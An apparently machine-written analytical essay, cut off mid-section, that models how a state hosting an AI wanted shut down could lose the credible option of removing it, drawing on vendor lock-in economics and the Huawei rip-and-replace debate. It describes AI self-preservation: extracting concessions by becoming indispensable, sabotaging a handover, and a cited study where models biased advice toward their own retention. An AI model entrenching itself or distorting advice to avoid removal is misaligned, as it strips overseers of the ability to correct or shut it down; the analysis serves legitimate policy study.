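# Vendor lock-in in critical infrastructure as a model of an AI's indispensability

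## What a threat of removal is, and what embedded technology does to it

Vendor lock-in occurs when a buyer could switch suppliers, but switching would cost more than staying with a worse or riskier one. Companies that buy software have worried about it for decades. Governments began to worry too when they found that their telephone networks, gas supplies and military software depended on suppliers they no longer trusted.

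The same position could arise with an artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose an AI system's developer or several governments want to shut it down, but one state lets it run on servers in its territory because it is useful. The state puts it to work in the tax office, then in hospital scheduling, then in the control of the power grid and the mobile network. Officials who are uneasy about the arrangement can reassure themselves that the state can remove the system if it misbehaves or demands too much. How reassuring that should be depends on how much disruption and expense removal would cause by then.

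A sheltered AI is a system that its developer or other states want shut down or returned, but that a state, the host, keeps running for its own advantage. A removal threat is the host's threat to expel the AI, or a state's threat to expel an ordinary supplier. The price of removal is all the expense and harm that expulsion would bring the host, from buying new equipment to suffering reprisals. A threat is hollow when carrying it out would hurt the host more than the harm it is meant to prevent, so that others stop believing it.

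### The condition

Write R for the price of removal and L for the loss the host expects from keeping the AI, including any concession the AI demands. On cost alone, the threat is believable only if

L > R

R and L are both totals over future years, at present value. Neither includes money the host has already spent on installing the AI, because that money is gone whether the host keeps the AI or removes it. R already counts the AI's benefit to the host, as performance the host would lose, so that benefit must not also be subtracted from L.

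L is the sum of h, the harm the host expects even if the AI asks for nothing, and c, the host's loss from the concession. The host is better off removing the AI when h + c exceeds R, so the largest concession the AI can extract is R − h, or R if the host expects no other harm.

Suppose a host puts the chance of a serious failure at one in fifty and the damage at 50 billion dollars, which makes h 1 billion. In the first year the AI handles paperwork for one ministry, and removing it would cost 2 billion. A demand worth 5 billion would bring L to 6 billion, three times R, so the host would do better to expel the system. Some years later the AI runs the tax office and part of the grid, and R has risen to 10 billion. The host's distrust and the demand are unchanged, so L is still 6 billion, but the host now loses less by giving in than by removing the AI. The same would be true of any concession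 worth up to 9 billion.

This is an upper limit, and bargaining determines where below it the two sides settle. The AI's position is also weak in one respect, because expulsion may lead to the shutdown its developer wants. The condition holds only "on cost alone" because governments sometimes carry out threats at a loss, for the sake of reputation or law.

### Switching costs, lock-in and hold-up

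Economists worked out most of this for ordinary buyers, in a literature that began growing rapidly in the 1980s with models by Paul Klemperer and others. *Coordination and Lock-In*, a later survey by Joseph Farrell and Klemperer (2006), explains that a buyer faces a switching cost when he has made an investment specific to his current seller and would have to duplicate it for a new one. The investment may be equipment, a working relationship, or time spent learning the product.

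Their core model has two periods and two identical sellers who cannot commit to future prices. Suppose the service costs 10 to provide in each period, and switching sellers costs the buyer 4. In the second period, the rival can offer a price of 10 at best. Switching would then cost the buyer 14 in total, so the incumbent charges just under 14. Both sellers anticipate this, so they compete in the first period to become the incumbent and drive the opening price down to 6. Over the two periods the buyer pays 20, which is what the service costs to provide.

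So lock-in need not hurt a buyer overall, because the good early terms compensate for the worse terms later. A host might likewise count the cheap and excellent service of the first years as compensation for later demands.

Farrell and Klemperer warn that the simplest models mislead. Compensating the locked-in buyer in advance works only if the parties can move gains efficiently from one period to another, and often they cannot. The model also requires several sellers to bid at the start, and a host that shelters one particular AI may never have taken competing bids. The ministers who benefit from the cheap years may also be out of office when the demands arrive.

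What a captive customer is worth to the supplier has a neat answer. Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Switching Costs*, take internet providers that charge p a month for a service costing them c, and that offer newcomers a discount d in the first month. A customer with switching cost s is indifferent between moving and staying when p − d + s = p, so the discount must equal s. Competition pushes each provider's profit on a customer to zero, discount included, which gives

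(p − c) + (p − c)/r = s

with r the monthly interest rate. The left side is the present value of every markup the customer will pay, so a customer is worth exactly his switching cost. The markup per period comes to s × r/(1 + r). The same arithmetic turns the host's lump sum into a yearly rent: at 5% annual interest, the 9 billion in the example above is about 430 million a year for good, with the first payment at once. A demand of that size might pass through a national budget without much debate.

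Shapiro and Varian assume that all providers are identical. The lecture slides *Recognizing Lock-In* give a more general rule, in which profit from a customer equals total switching costs plus any advantage in quality or cost. The advantage matters for AI because, if the sheltered system is much better than the next one available, the host would lose that advantage by switching, even if the switch went smoothly.

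How strongly lock-in holds buyers is less settled. Varian, in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, describes switching costs so large that changing supplier becomes "virtually unthinkable", while Farrell and Klemperer write that lock-in is "seldom absolute". They review a study by Shane Greenstein, who found that American federal agencies in the 1970s tended to buy mainframe computers from the vendor they already had, even after he controlled for other influences on the choice. This is evidence that the agencies favoured incumbents, but it doesn't show how much switching would have cost them. Farrell and Klemperer note that few studies measure switching costs directly.

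Hold-up occurs when one party has sunk money into an arrangement that is worth little elsewhere and the other uses that position to reopen the terms. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) define the quasi-rent of an asset as its value above what it would be worth to the next best user. If a host's data links and software are worth 3 billion with the sheltered AI running on them and half a billion with any other system, the quasi-rent is 2.5 billion, and the other party could capture up to that amount.

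Oliver Williamson built a theory of contracts around this kind of dependence. His Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), separates generic assets, for which simple market contracts usually work well, from specific ones, which make buyer and supplier depend on each other. No complex contract covers every possible event, and one side may abandon the spirit of the deal when a disturbance raises the stakes. Firms often respond by taking the work in-house. A host could likewise seize the servers and the model, but it could own an AI system without controlling what the system does.

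### What goes into the price of removal

For a host, R has at least five parts:

- Equipment and software. The host must replace whatever works only with the departing system. *Recognizing Lock-In* gives the example of Bell Atlantic, an American telephone company whose AT&T switches ran on a proprietary operating system, which made changing them very expensive.
- Lost service. Tax payments, calls or hospital appointments fail or slow down while the change is under way.
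- Poorer performance. The replacement may do the job less well for years.
- Retraining. Staff have to learn the new system, or relearn how to do the work themselves.
- Retaliation. A foreign supplier's government may answer with trade measures. A sheltered AI might do damage on its way out, or withhold what the host needs for an orderly handover.

The purchase price of a replacement is a poor guide to the total cost of switching. Varian cites a study in which installing a large business-software system cost eleven times the price of the software, because of infrastructure upgrades, consultants and retraining. That figure is for installation, but a buyer who changes supplier has to install a new system. The new supplier has costs too. In an example from the slides, moving to another internet provider costs the customer 50 dollars and the new provider 25, so the move makes sense only if the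 new provider can earn more than 75 dollars from it.

Some parts of R shrink as equipment ages, while others, such as training and accumulated data, grow. The host can also influence them. *Managing Lock-In* (Varian 1998) advises buyers to bargain before they are locked in, keep a second source, hold on to their own data, and actually switch suppliers in some parts of the business or some regions. For a host, that means keeping a substitute (another supplier or system that can take over the function) and a fallback (whatever keeps the function going during the change, such as older equipment or trained people). Both cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong.

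### From dependence on AI to the case of Huawei

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that dependence on AI reinforces itself in a similar way. Once automated operations set the pace, it argues, keeping up takes more automation, people lose the skills to take over again, and shutting the systems off would eventually do too much harm to be practical. It adds that removing AI from the military would endanger a nation's security. In the terms used above, R rises until no plausible L exceeds it. The paper gives no measurements to support these claims.

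Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that delegation and institutional dependence could gradually erode human control. But they point out that delegation alone does not show that the loss is permanent, since people may keep decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

The off switch that Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind stops AI across an economy. But a host that expels one sheltered AI might give that AI's work to another system within months, so R could stay modest even in a country that cannot do without AI. The useful comparison is therefore with a state that wanted to keep a function but remove one supplier of it.

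Huawei, founded in Shenzhen in 1987, is such a supplier. It became the world's largest maker of telecom network equipment, and operators in many countries built their mobile networks with its products. Governments came to distrust it mainly because of what Beijing could make it do. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, and a vendor that maintains and updates a network's software might be able to spy on the traffic or disrupt it. Huawei has denied that it would do either. The United States pressed its allies to exclude the company, but several kept buying its equipment because it was good and cheap. European policy now uses the term "high-risk supplier" for a vendor judged open to interference by a foreign government.

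The telecom case clearly resembles that of a sheltered AI. In both, a useful system comes from a source of doubtful loyalty, outsiders press for its removal, and the state benefits from keeping it while it spreads through the network. Some governments eventually ordered the equipment removed, and the cost of doing so is on record. Applying that record to an AI is an inference, because a base station cannot make demands and a telecom vendor that loses one country can still sell to others.

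## Two views: a high price of removal empties the threat, or it is a bill that states pay

Removing an established supplier is expensive, and people draw opposite conclusions from this. The hollow-threat view holds that once removal becomes expensive enough, others stop believing a state's threat to do it, and the supplier has little to fear. The bill view holds that removal is a public expense like many others, that the people who quote the price often exaggerate it, and that governments pay once they are worried enough.

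The two views imply different policies for the host of a sheltered AI. If the high price of removal means the threat isn't credible, the host has to limit what the AI does from the first year, while limits are still easy to impose. If the host would pay for removal despite the price, it can use the AI widely and set money aside for removing it.

### Why a high price might empty the threat

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic argument in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He wanted to know how Nazi Germany had turned ordinary trade with the smaller countries of south-eastern Europe into power over them. Any sovereign state can stop trade across its borders, so a partner that would suffer badly from a stoppage has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if nobody makes a threat.

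Hirschman argues that a country's influence over a trading partner grows with the partner's gain from the trade and with how long and painful it would be for the partner to find other buyers and suppliers. The partner suffers much the same pain whichever side ends the trade, so the argument also applies to a host that expels an AI, because the host interrupts its own supply.

Hirschman also argued that exporters who sell mainly to one country will press their own government to stay on good terms with that country. This matters for the condition L > R because R is the cost to the host as a whole, but ministers hear from whoever complains loudest. Suppose that removing an AI would cost 5 billion dollars and keeping it would cost 6 billion. The government should expel it. But if the 5 billion falls on a few hospital groups and the tax office, while the 6 billion is spread across all taxpayers,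 the government may well keep the AI, in which case the threat fails even though L > R.

The Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes a working paper in which Ernest Liu of Princeton and David Yang of Harvard test Hirschman's predictions about this kind of influence. They estimate how much pressure each country could apply by threatening to disrupt trade. They find that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. This fits the idea that being hard to replace matters more than being big. But the estimates measure potential pressure, and a country under pressure can still refuse to comply.

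In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished sensitivity from vulnerability. A country is sensitive if a disruption hurts it before it has changed any policy, and vulnerable if the disruption still hurts after it has done what it can to adjust. If two countries each import 35% of their oil but only one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable to a price rise.

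A host's price of removal includes both sensitivity, meaning temporary disruption such as six weeks of failed tax payments, and vulnerability, meaning lasting loss such as a power grid that runs less efficiently for good because the next-best AI is worse. The lasting loss is usually larger. For example, an outage might cost 1 billion once, while losing half a billion a year forever is equivalent to losing about 10 billion today at 5% interest. A fallback can also carry the host through the disruption, but only an equally good substitute ends the lasting loss. The hollow-threat view therefore depends on vulnerability, and evidence that removal would be chaotic at first does little to support it.

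Keohane and Nye traced power to unequal dependence between two parties that need each other. By that standard, the AI's need for a host weakens its position, and a host with few alternatives to the AI may still have more power.

Hendrycks and colleagues foresee a self-reinforcing dependence on AI that ends in "irreversible entanglement". In their account, firms and armies give up control through small steps that each save time or money, without anyone ever deciding to hand it over.

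*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives further reasons why a state would let this happen. Governments fear falling behind rivals that rely on AI for defence and economic planning. AI could also make administration cheaper, and it may look easier to control than officials, who take bribes and build power bases. The paper also argues that people and firms stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which would erode the fallback before the AI arrives.

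*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that governments have served their citizens tolerably well partly because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials who could refuse an order. States that live on oil revenue need taxpayers less and tend to answer to them less. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if AI systems come to produce most of the revenue and do most of the policing. They write about AI in general, not the expulsion of one system, but their argument implies that the citizens who might demand an AI's expulsion would lose influence with the government as the AI gained it.

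Put together, the hollow-threat view has five steps, and its supporters have argued for only two of them:

1. Competition and convenience push the host to give the AI more and more public functions. (Argued, from incentives.)
2. Each new function raises R, because the people and older systems that used to do the work disappear. (Argued, again from incentives, with no figures for any country.)
3. R rises faster than L. (Assumed.)
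4. No other system can take over the work at a tolerable cost. (Assumed. The AI papers are about giving up AI altogether, not about replacing one system.)
5. The government gives way once R exceeds L, and the AI can tell that it will. (Assumed.)

The third assumption is that the expected harm h stays the same as R rises. In the earlier tax-and-grid example, R rose from 2 billion to 10 billion while h stayed at 1 billion. But a system that runs part of a grid can surely do more damage than one that handles paperwork. If the damage from a serious failure grew tenfold, h would also be 10 billion, and the smallest demand would make expulsion worthwhile. Embedding empties the threat only if it raises the cost of leaving faster than the cost of staying. Dependence alone doesn't guarantee this, but it may well happen in practice, because ministers can see the invoice for a replacement and can only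 imagine the failure.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* from another angle. He argues that it describes only feedback loops that strengthen the danger, whereas people in real societies notice what is happening, organise, form opposing camps and resist what they feel others are imposing on them. If he is right, alarm about a sheltered AI would grow along with its role, and ministers would hear from its opponents as well as from the hospitals and the tax office.

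Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and they answer that companies enriched by AI would use the money to influence both policy and public opinion. Neither side has evidence about which force is stronger, and Jedlička calls his historical analogies mainly heuristic. He counts lock-in among the mechanisms he expects to matter, but he disputes the idea that nobody would fight it.

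### Why removal may be only a bill

Network equipment wears out, so an operator that switches brands when a base station is due for replacement loses little. The cost of removing a vendor is therefore the cost of replacing its equipment early, which can be much less than the price of a new network.

Strand Consult, a Danish telecom consultancy that favours removal, has pressed this argument hardest. Its *The real cost to rip and replace untrusted equipment from telecom networks* maintains that no European country has torn out its Chinese equipment all at once. Operators stop buying it and replace what they have as the technology changes. The firm's favourite example is Denmark, where Huawei had built two of the three 4G mobile networks and both operators changed supplier when they upgraded to 5G, according to Strand Consult's *European Commission’s Proposal Wants to Secure Telecom and 17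 Other Critical Industries*. Denmark was still among the first European countries to launch 5G. The firm adds that five operators in Denmark, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands have reported no extra cost or delay from changing supplier. But an operator can bear a cost without reporting it, and these operators changed supplier at a convenient moment.

Removal can also begin with the parts that matter most. A mobile network has a core, which routes traffic and manages subscribers, and a radio network of antennas and base stations. Vodafone told investors in February 2020 that it would remove Huawei from its European core networks within five years, at a cost of about 200 million euros. A host could likewise remove an AI from grid controls first and from paperwork later. This works only if the host can separate the functions, which becomes harder once one system passes data and decisions between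 them.

Vodafone's other statements on that call support the opposing view. The company argued that it could not justify replacing modern 4G radio equipment faster, and that doing so might delay 5G. So a low price for replacing the core shows little about the price of replacing the whole network.

High prices are also suspect because the companies that quote them may want compensation. Strand Consult accuses some operators of overstating the cost of replacing radio equipment, and says their estimates do not always match what the change has cost elsewhere. Its main example is BT, the largest British operator, which told investors in January 2020 that restrictions on Huawei would cost it 100 million pounds a year for five years. Strand Consult puts BT's total investment over those five years at about 24 billion pounds, so the restrictions would have used about 2% of that. BT brought the spending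 forward instead of postponing other work.

The BT figure needs some care because BT gave it six months before the government ordered complete removal, when Britain had only capped Huawei's share of the radio network and excluded it from the core. Companies also have reason to sound calm to investors and alarmed to a minister who might reimburse them. The consultancy has argued for removal since 2018, so it is not a neutral judge of the difference.

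An inflated estimate of the cost of removal can still frighten a government. Hirschman's exporters can lobby even if they are wrong about their losses. The view that states will pay the bill therefore needs a reason why ministers would hold firm, and the economist Thomas Schelling supplied one.

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls summarizing his idea in the sentence "in bargaining, weakness is often strength". Suppose two parties would both accept any of a range of deals rather than have no deal at all. Whichever deal they choose within the range, one of them would have settled for less, and the other knows it. The situation alone doesn't determine which deal they reach. A party can settle the matter by visibly giving up its freedom to retreat, because the other side must then either accept its terms or have no deal.

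Law is one way to give up that freedom. The political scientist Macartan Humphreys quotes Schelling's example of an executive that negotiates under a statute when the legislature will not reconvene soon. Everyone can see that the executive cannot yield. A host could pass a law requiring the removal of any AI that commits one of a list of acts, leaving the minister no discretion.

Let K be what it would cost the host's government to go back on such a commitment, including the fight to repeal the law and the anger of allies who relied on it. The threat is then believable if

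L + K > R

and the largest concession the AI can extract falls from R − h to R − h − K. In the tax-and-grid example, a K of 5 billion lowers the limit from 9 billion to 4 billion, and a demand worth 5 billion, which the host would otherwise have accepted, now leads to expulsion.

This protection carries a risk. If the AI misjudges the host and makes the demand anyway, the host has to spend 10 billion to avoid a loss of 6 billion. The law is also only as binding as it is hard to amend, and the legislature that passed it will hear from the same hospitals and contractors as the minister. Humphreys describes the well-known conjecture that hawkish groups at home strengthen a negotiator abroad, but groups that profit from the AI would weaken the host's position.

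### What a deadline saves, and what it leaves in place

The following example illustrates how much it helps to wait for equipment to wear out. The arithmetic is this report's own and uses no operator's data. Suppose that equipment lasts 8 years, that its ages are evenly spread, and that its value falls in a straight line from the purchase price to zero. The operator stops buying from the old supplier on the day of the order, and each unit already in place stays until it wears out or the deadline comes.

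With a deadline T years away, units with less than T years left wear out in time and waste nothing. The remaining share of the fleet, (8 − T)/8, comes out early. Those units have between zero and 8 − T years of life left at the deadline, so on average they lose half of (8 − T)/8 of their price. Multiplying the two gives the waste as a share of what the whole fleet would cost to replace:

waste = ½ × ((8 − T)/8)²

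The table also gives the supplier's continued presence in fleet-years, where one fleet-year means the whole fleet in place for one year.

| Deadline | Value wasted | Fleet still in place just before the deadline | Presence after the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 50% | 100% | 0 fleet-years |
| 3 years | about 20% | 62.5% | 2.4 fleet-years |
| 7 years | about 1% | 12.5% | 3.9 fleet-years |

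A government that moves the deadline from three years to seven saves about 19% of the fleet's value but keeps the supplier for another 1.5 fleet-years. In this example, each fleet-year the government eliminates costs the same amount, an eighth of the fleet's value.

The example also shows how honest people can quote very different prices for the same removal. If a fleet would cost 4 billion to replace and the deadline is three years away, the price could be the full 4 billion, the 2.5 billion needed to replace units still working at the deadline, or the remaining value of those discarded units, about 780 million. Such choices help explain how estimates for Europe could range from Strand Consult's 3.5 billion dollars to the 55 billion euros that TechRadar's *Cost of replacing Huawei kit in Europe* takes from a report by the GSMA, the mobile operators' association.

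How much a removal deadline wastes depends largely on the age of the equipment. If equipment lasts eight years, a three-year deadline wastes half the value of a network bought a year ago and none of the value of one that is already five years old. The Register's *Why worry about cost of banning certain Chinese comms providers?* (2019) quotes Strand Consult's claim that 70% of Europe's networks were three to five years old and so ready for replacement. Equipment of that age still has between three eighths and five eighths of its value, so the claim makes sense only if the move to 5G would have forced operators to replace it anyway.

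The calculation includes only the equipment part of R. A longer deadline probably reduces lost service and the strain of retraining as well, since the operator can change one region at a time. It doesn't help if the replacement performs worse, and a foreign government can retaliate against a slow expulsion as easily as a quick one.

Both views need qualifying. The bill view is right that removal can be cheap, but cheap removal is slow, and the supplier's equipment stays in use until it is finished. The danger that a supplier might switch off its equipment shrinks as the equipment is removed. But if a single compromised unit is enough to spy on a ministry, that danger lasts for the full seven years before the deadline, even though only an eighth of the equipment remains at the end.

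It helps to remove the sensitive parts first. Suppose the core makes up 10% of the fleet's value, and the operator removes it immediately but allows seven years to remove the rest. The supplier loses its most useful position immediately, and the waste is a little under 6% of the fleet's value, about a ninth of the cost of removing everything at once.

The difficulty for the hollow-threat view is that R depends on how quickly the host removes the supplier. A state that cannot afford to expel a supplier this year may easily afford to do so over seven years. A high price for immediate removal therefore does not show that the supplier is safe from expulsion, but it does prevent the host from acting quickly. A host that discovers its AI has been falsifying grid data needs to remove it immediately, and an affordable seven-year plan would help it little. Slow expulsion also deters less, because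 the penalty lies years ahead. Once the host has announced the expulsion, the AI has less to lose by behaving badly while it still does much of the host's work.

### Where the views part

The disagreement depends partly on how steeply the price rises. If R grows in proportion to the number of functions, a finance ministry can follow it and stop in time. If R jumps when functions start to depend on one another, removal may become unaffordable without the host noticing. Ji's *US replacement of Chinese IT equipment will cost billions of dollars more* reports on a hearing about extending the American removal programme beyond Huawei and ZTE equipment in rural networks. An analyst said that eliminating all designated Chinese technology from every network would be "prohibitively expensive, if not impossible". That suggests the price climbs steeply as the scope widens, though it is one person's judgement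 and concerns many suppliers at once.

How strongly a case supports either view depends on whether the supplier can be replaced. Huawei has competitors, such as Ericsson and Nokia, that sell the same kind of equipment. If governments give up on removing Huawei even with these substitutes available, that strongly supports the view that a high price of removal makes the threat hollow. Successful removal would be weaker evidence that states will pay the price, because a host might have no comparable replacement for its AI.

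The time that removal takes has to be compared with how quickly the supplier could do harm and how quickly the state goes on embedding the supplier. In the worked example, the operator stops buying on the first day and then retires an eighth of the fleet each year. But a host that keeps giving its AI new work during the phase-out could be more dependent at the end than at the start.

The last point of dispute is whether governments back down when they see the cost of removal. Operators' expectations can decide the outcome. An operator that believes in a seven-year deadline stops buying from the old supplier and wastes about 1% of its fleet. If it expects the government to give way, it keeps buying, and after seven years its equipment is as new on average as it was at the start. Enforcing the deadline then wastes 50% of the fleet, and the minister deciding whether to enforce it faces the full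 cost of an immediate removal.

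## The view that a telecom supplier is the wrong model for an AI

So far, the dispute over whether governments pay for removal or back down has relied mostly on the example of telecom equipment. Some differences between an AI and a base station suggest that a host could expel an AI more easily than an operator can replace its antennas, while others suggest that the host could hardly expel it at all.

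### Why an AI may be easier to expel

A telecom operator that changes vendor has to send crews up its masts, but a program that uses an AI model usually sends it a request over a network and gets text or code back. To change models, a programmer puts a different name in the request and adjusts the prompts, the written instructions that go with it. In *Up the Stack*, an essay on how AI companies might make lasting profits, Narayanan and Kapur call today's switching costs minimal. They argue that the leading models perform much alike and that routing tools already let one program work with several providers.

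AI models also have many rivals. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. The marketplace grew from 253 models and 43 developers in January 2025 to 651 models and 85 developers by December. The most popular model typically kept its place for only a few months.

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, measured how much code projects rewrite when they change models. When a developer retires a model, every program that calls it fails until someone changes the code, so a retirement resembles the expulsion of a supplier at a fixed date. Kim matched 5,139 such changes in public software projects to retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Projects that only sent prompts typically added six lines of code, and those that used the model as an agent, able to operate other software, added 63. Projects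 that had trained the old model further on their own data added nearly 700, because that training did not transfer to the new model.

Even a 700-line repair is trivial for a state. But Kim estimates that 82% of projects changed models only after the shutdown date, and only 55% of those late changes came within three months of it. Some of these programs were probably idle, since 45% of the genuine late changes that Kim's coders checked were planned work with no mention of a failure. Still, popular projects were no more likely to change on time than obscure ones. Longer notice helped more, as 89% of changes came late with Anthropic's 60 to 114 days of notice, compared with 13% for an OpenAI service that closed after a year's notice.

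Some of the failures were also hard to notice. One program that identified dog breeds began to answer "Golden Retriever" to everything, because its error handling hid that the model was no longer available. A benefits office with that fault might do more harm than one that closed.

Buyers also don't move as freely as the technology allows. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the others gave one model over 90% of their work. Only 8% of the projects in Kim's data that named their new model went to another provider. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* notes that users often stay with older models on OpenRouter, even though swapping is easy there. It suggests that experimenting may be expensive or that users have built their applications around one model, though they may also prefer the older model.

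Cloud computing, which is also rented software and computing power, has a longer record. Britain's competition authority found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch provider, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. The communications regulator Ofcom, in its *Cloud services market study final report*, worried about limits on customers' ability to "credibly threaten to switch away", which is the commercial version of the removal threat. Some of the obstacles were contractual, such as the fees for moving data out, which Amazon and Microsoft later agreed to act on, as Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* reports. Satisfied customers also stay, so the low switching rate doesn't measure how hard it is to leave, but it does show that a product being software is a poor reason to expect customers to leave it.

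Software is also harder to find than a telecom mast. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that stopping one copy of a system ends the wider activity only if the other parts depend on that copy or someone can stop them too. A host would need a list of everywhere its AI runs, which is much easier to keep from the start than to compile during an expulsion.

### Why an AI may be harder to expel

An operator that removes Huawei still has the engineers who planned and ran the network, whereas an AI that assesses tax returns may have replaced the assessors. Narayanan and Kapur consider models interchangeable today, but they expect that to change if companies adopt AI "digital workers" that serve every team and accumulate knowledge nobody has written down. They write that unless the buyer can move that knowledge elsewhere, it will have an employee that "effectively cannot be fired". Their forecast is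 about companies, which they expect to resist the idea for this reason. A host could also resist, by requiring the AI to record its procedures and by keeping some assessors at work.

The host may also have no other supplier to turn to. Demirer and colleagues found that most of the new developers on OpenRouter specialised in open models, which anyone can download and run, while the number of companies with closed models stayed fairly stable. Those companies can refuse a customer, and their governments can order them to. Open models are much harder to withhold, and O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a plan for restricting AI models after release, concede that their restrictions are largely unenforceable once a model is open. But open models handled under 30% of the traffic despite being about 90% cheaper than closed ones with similar test scores, so buyers evidently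 did not regard them as full equivalents.

The cost of removing an AI can depend more on the number of substitutes than on anything else. Suppose the sheltered AI saves the host 3 billion dollars a year compared with doing the work by hand, and the next-best system would save 2.5 billion. Expelling the AI would then cost the host half a billion a year, or 10 billion in present value at 5% interest. If no other system were available, it would cost the full 3 billion a year, or 60 billion in present value. That loss would fall to under 6 billion if an equally good system arrived after two years. The cost therefore depends heavily on how long the AI stays unique, and the turnover on OpenRouter suggests that a lead may not last. Narayanan and Kapur likewise expect the frontier to stay competitive.

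Governments that want the AI shut down also have a reason to supply a replacement, since that would make it easier for the host to comply. The host would have to trust them to keep supplying the replacement after the old system was gone.

The telecom comparison also fits poorly because an AI can write the software that other systems run on. Sienicki and Sienicki cite AlphaEvolve, which combines language models with automated testing and has improved algorithms and computing infrastructure, including components used to train AI. Removing Huawei's equipment also removes its software, but code that an AI wrote for the power grid remains after the AI is removed, and the host may not trust it.

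Let u be the harm the host still expects from that code after the expulsion. Removal then spares the host only L − u, so the threat is believable only if

L − u > R

and the largest concession the AI can extract rises from R − h to R − h + u. If R is 10 billion, h is 8 billion and three quarters of that harm would come from code already in place, the limit rises from 2 billion to 8 billion. Deep distrust no longer protects the host, because expulsion would not remove what it distrusts. The host could rewrite the code instead, but the cost of doing so would then be part of R.

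### The AI's own stake in staying

A telecom vendor wants revenue and can look for it elsewhere, but a sheltered AI may have only one place to run. The usual reason for thinking it would care about losing that place is instrumental convergence, the idea that an agent can achieve almost any goal better if it continues to exist, so capable agents are likely to protect their existence whatever they want.

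*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) disputes the last step. Agents have several goals of differing weight, and survival may serve one of them while damaging the rest. If an AI is meant to collect taxes efficiently and also to obey ministers, staying in service would help it collect taxes, but refusing an order to leave would be disobedient. Nobody can infer that an AI would resist removal without knowing its goals and their weights.

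If the sceptics are right, an AI with no stake in staying would make no demands for its own sake. But the host would also lose a deterrent, because the threat of removal only deters a supplier that minds being removed. The AI would not behave better for fear of expulsion, however low R was. Removing it would still work as a remedy.

An AI that does want to stay has little reason to behave well once its expulsion is certain. A company that sabotaged a departing customer would frighten its other customers, but an AI with a single host has no other customers to lose. The host might give the AI some reason for restraint by promising to store the model instead of deleting it. Kim notes that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made that commitment for the models it retires. Whether storage would matter to the AI depends, again, on its goals.

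The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was partly about what a supplier could do in response. Government lawyers argued that the company could switch off Claude or send harmful updates during military operations, according to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). Anthropic told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch" and could not see the system once the Pentagon had deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Both sides were arguing a case, but even if Anthropic is right, its answer would not reassure a host that is worried about the model itself, because the model is already inside the network and needs no remote access.

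The AI may also influence what the host believes about depending on it, because officials who consult it about everything else will probably ask it how far to rely on it, or what replacing it would involve. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They gave 23 models 1,000 invented decisions about whether to replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better on standard tests. Each model faced each decision twice, once as the system in use and once as its replacement. The scores were the same both times, so a consistent model would give the same advice in both roles.

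Thirteen of the models changed their advice with their role in more than 40% of cases. They advised the host company to keep the old system when they played the old system, and to install the new one when they played the new one. As incumbents they often cited switching costs that weren't in the scenario, and as challengers they dismissed them. When the researchers asked for a neutral opinion on two other systems, the models' answers mostly matched those they gave as challengers, which suggests that playing the incumbent caused the distortion. The distortion persisted when the scenario described the incumbent as a known security risk.

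Models differed widely, with a rate of 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A low rate doesn't prove good judgement, because in a separate test with real products, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by almost any rival, including some with weaker published results. Migliarini and colleagues also say they measured choices, not motives. The scenarios were artificial, and some models may have recognised them as tests.

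An AI's motive for overstating the cost of its removal matters less to the host than the error itself. If removal would cost 5 billion and keeping the AI would cost 6 billion, an estimate of 8 billion for removal would lead the host to give in when it should expel the AI. Telecom operators who want compensation have a similar reason to exaggerate, but a ministry can check their figures with a consultant. It could also check the AI's figures if it still had people or another system able to do so.

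### Five features side by side

The third column below describes an extreme case. A real host might well fall between the second and the third.

| Feature | Telecom equipment | Commercial AI model with competitors | Sheltered AI without competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical installation | Antennas, base stations and core equipment at many sites | Servers that can run another model | Servers that can run another model, if the host can find every copy |
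| Number of substitutes | A few vendors with comparable products | Many models, several of them close to the best | None of equal ability, perhaps weaker open models |
| Who holds the know-how | The operator's engineers and the vendor | Mostly the customer's staff, while they still do part of the work | Mostly the AI, once it has replaced the staff |
| What the supplier can do in response | Stop maintenance and updates; its government may retaliate | Sue, end support, or cut access where it runs the model itself | Obstruct the handover, do damage from inside, or give distorted advice |
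| What the supplier loses if expelled | Revenue from one country | Revenue from one customer | Possibly its only place to run |

Nearly all the evidence about replacing AI concerns commercial models with competitors. These models use the same technology as a sheltered AI but differ from the extreme case on every row except the first. A quick, trouble-free change from one commercial model to another would therefore show that the software is easy to replace, but it would show little about a host that has no alternative or no staff.

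### Which parts of the price carry over

The telecom comparison can still be useful if it gets some parts of the price right, and the host knows which.

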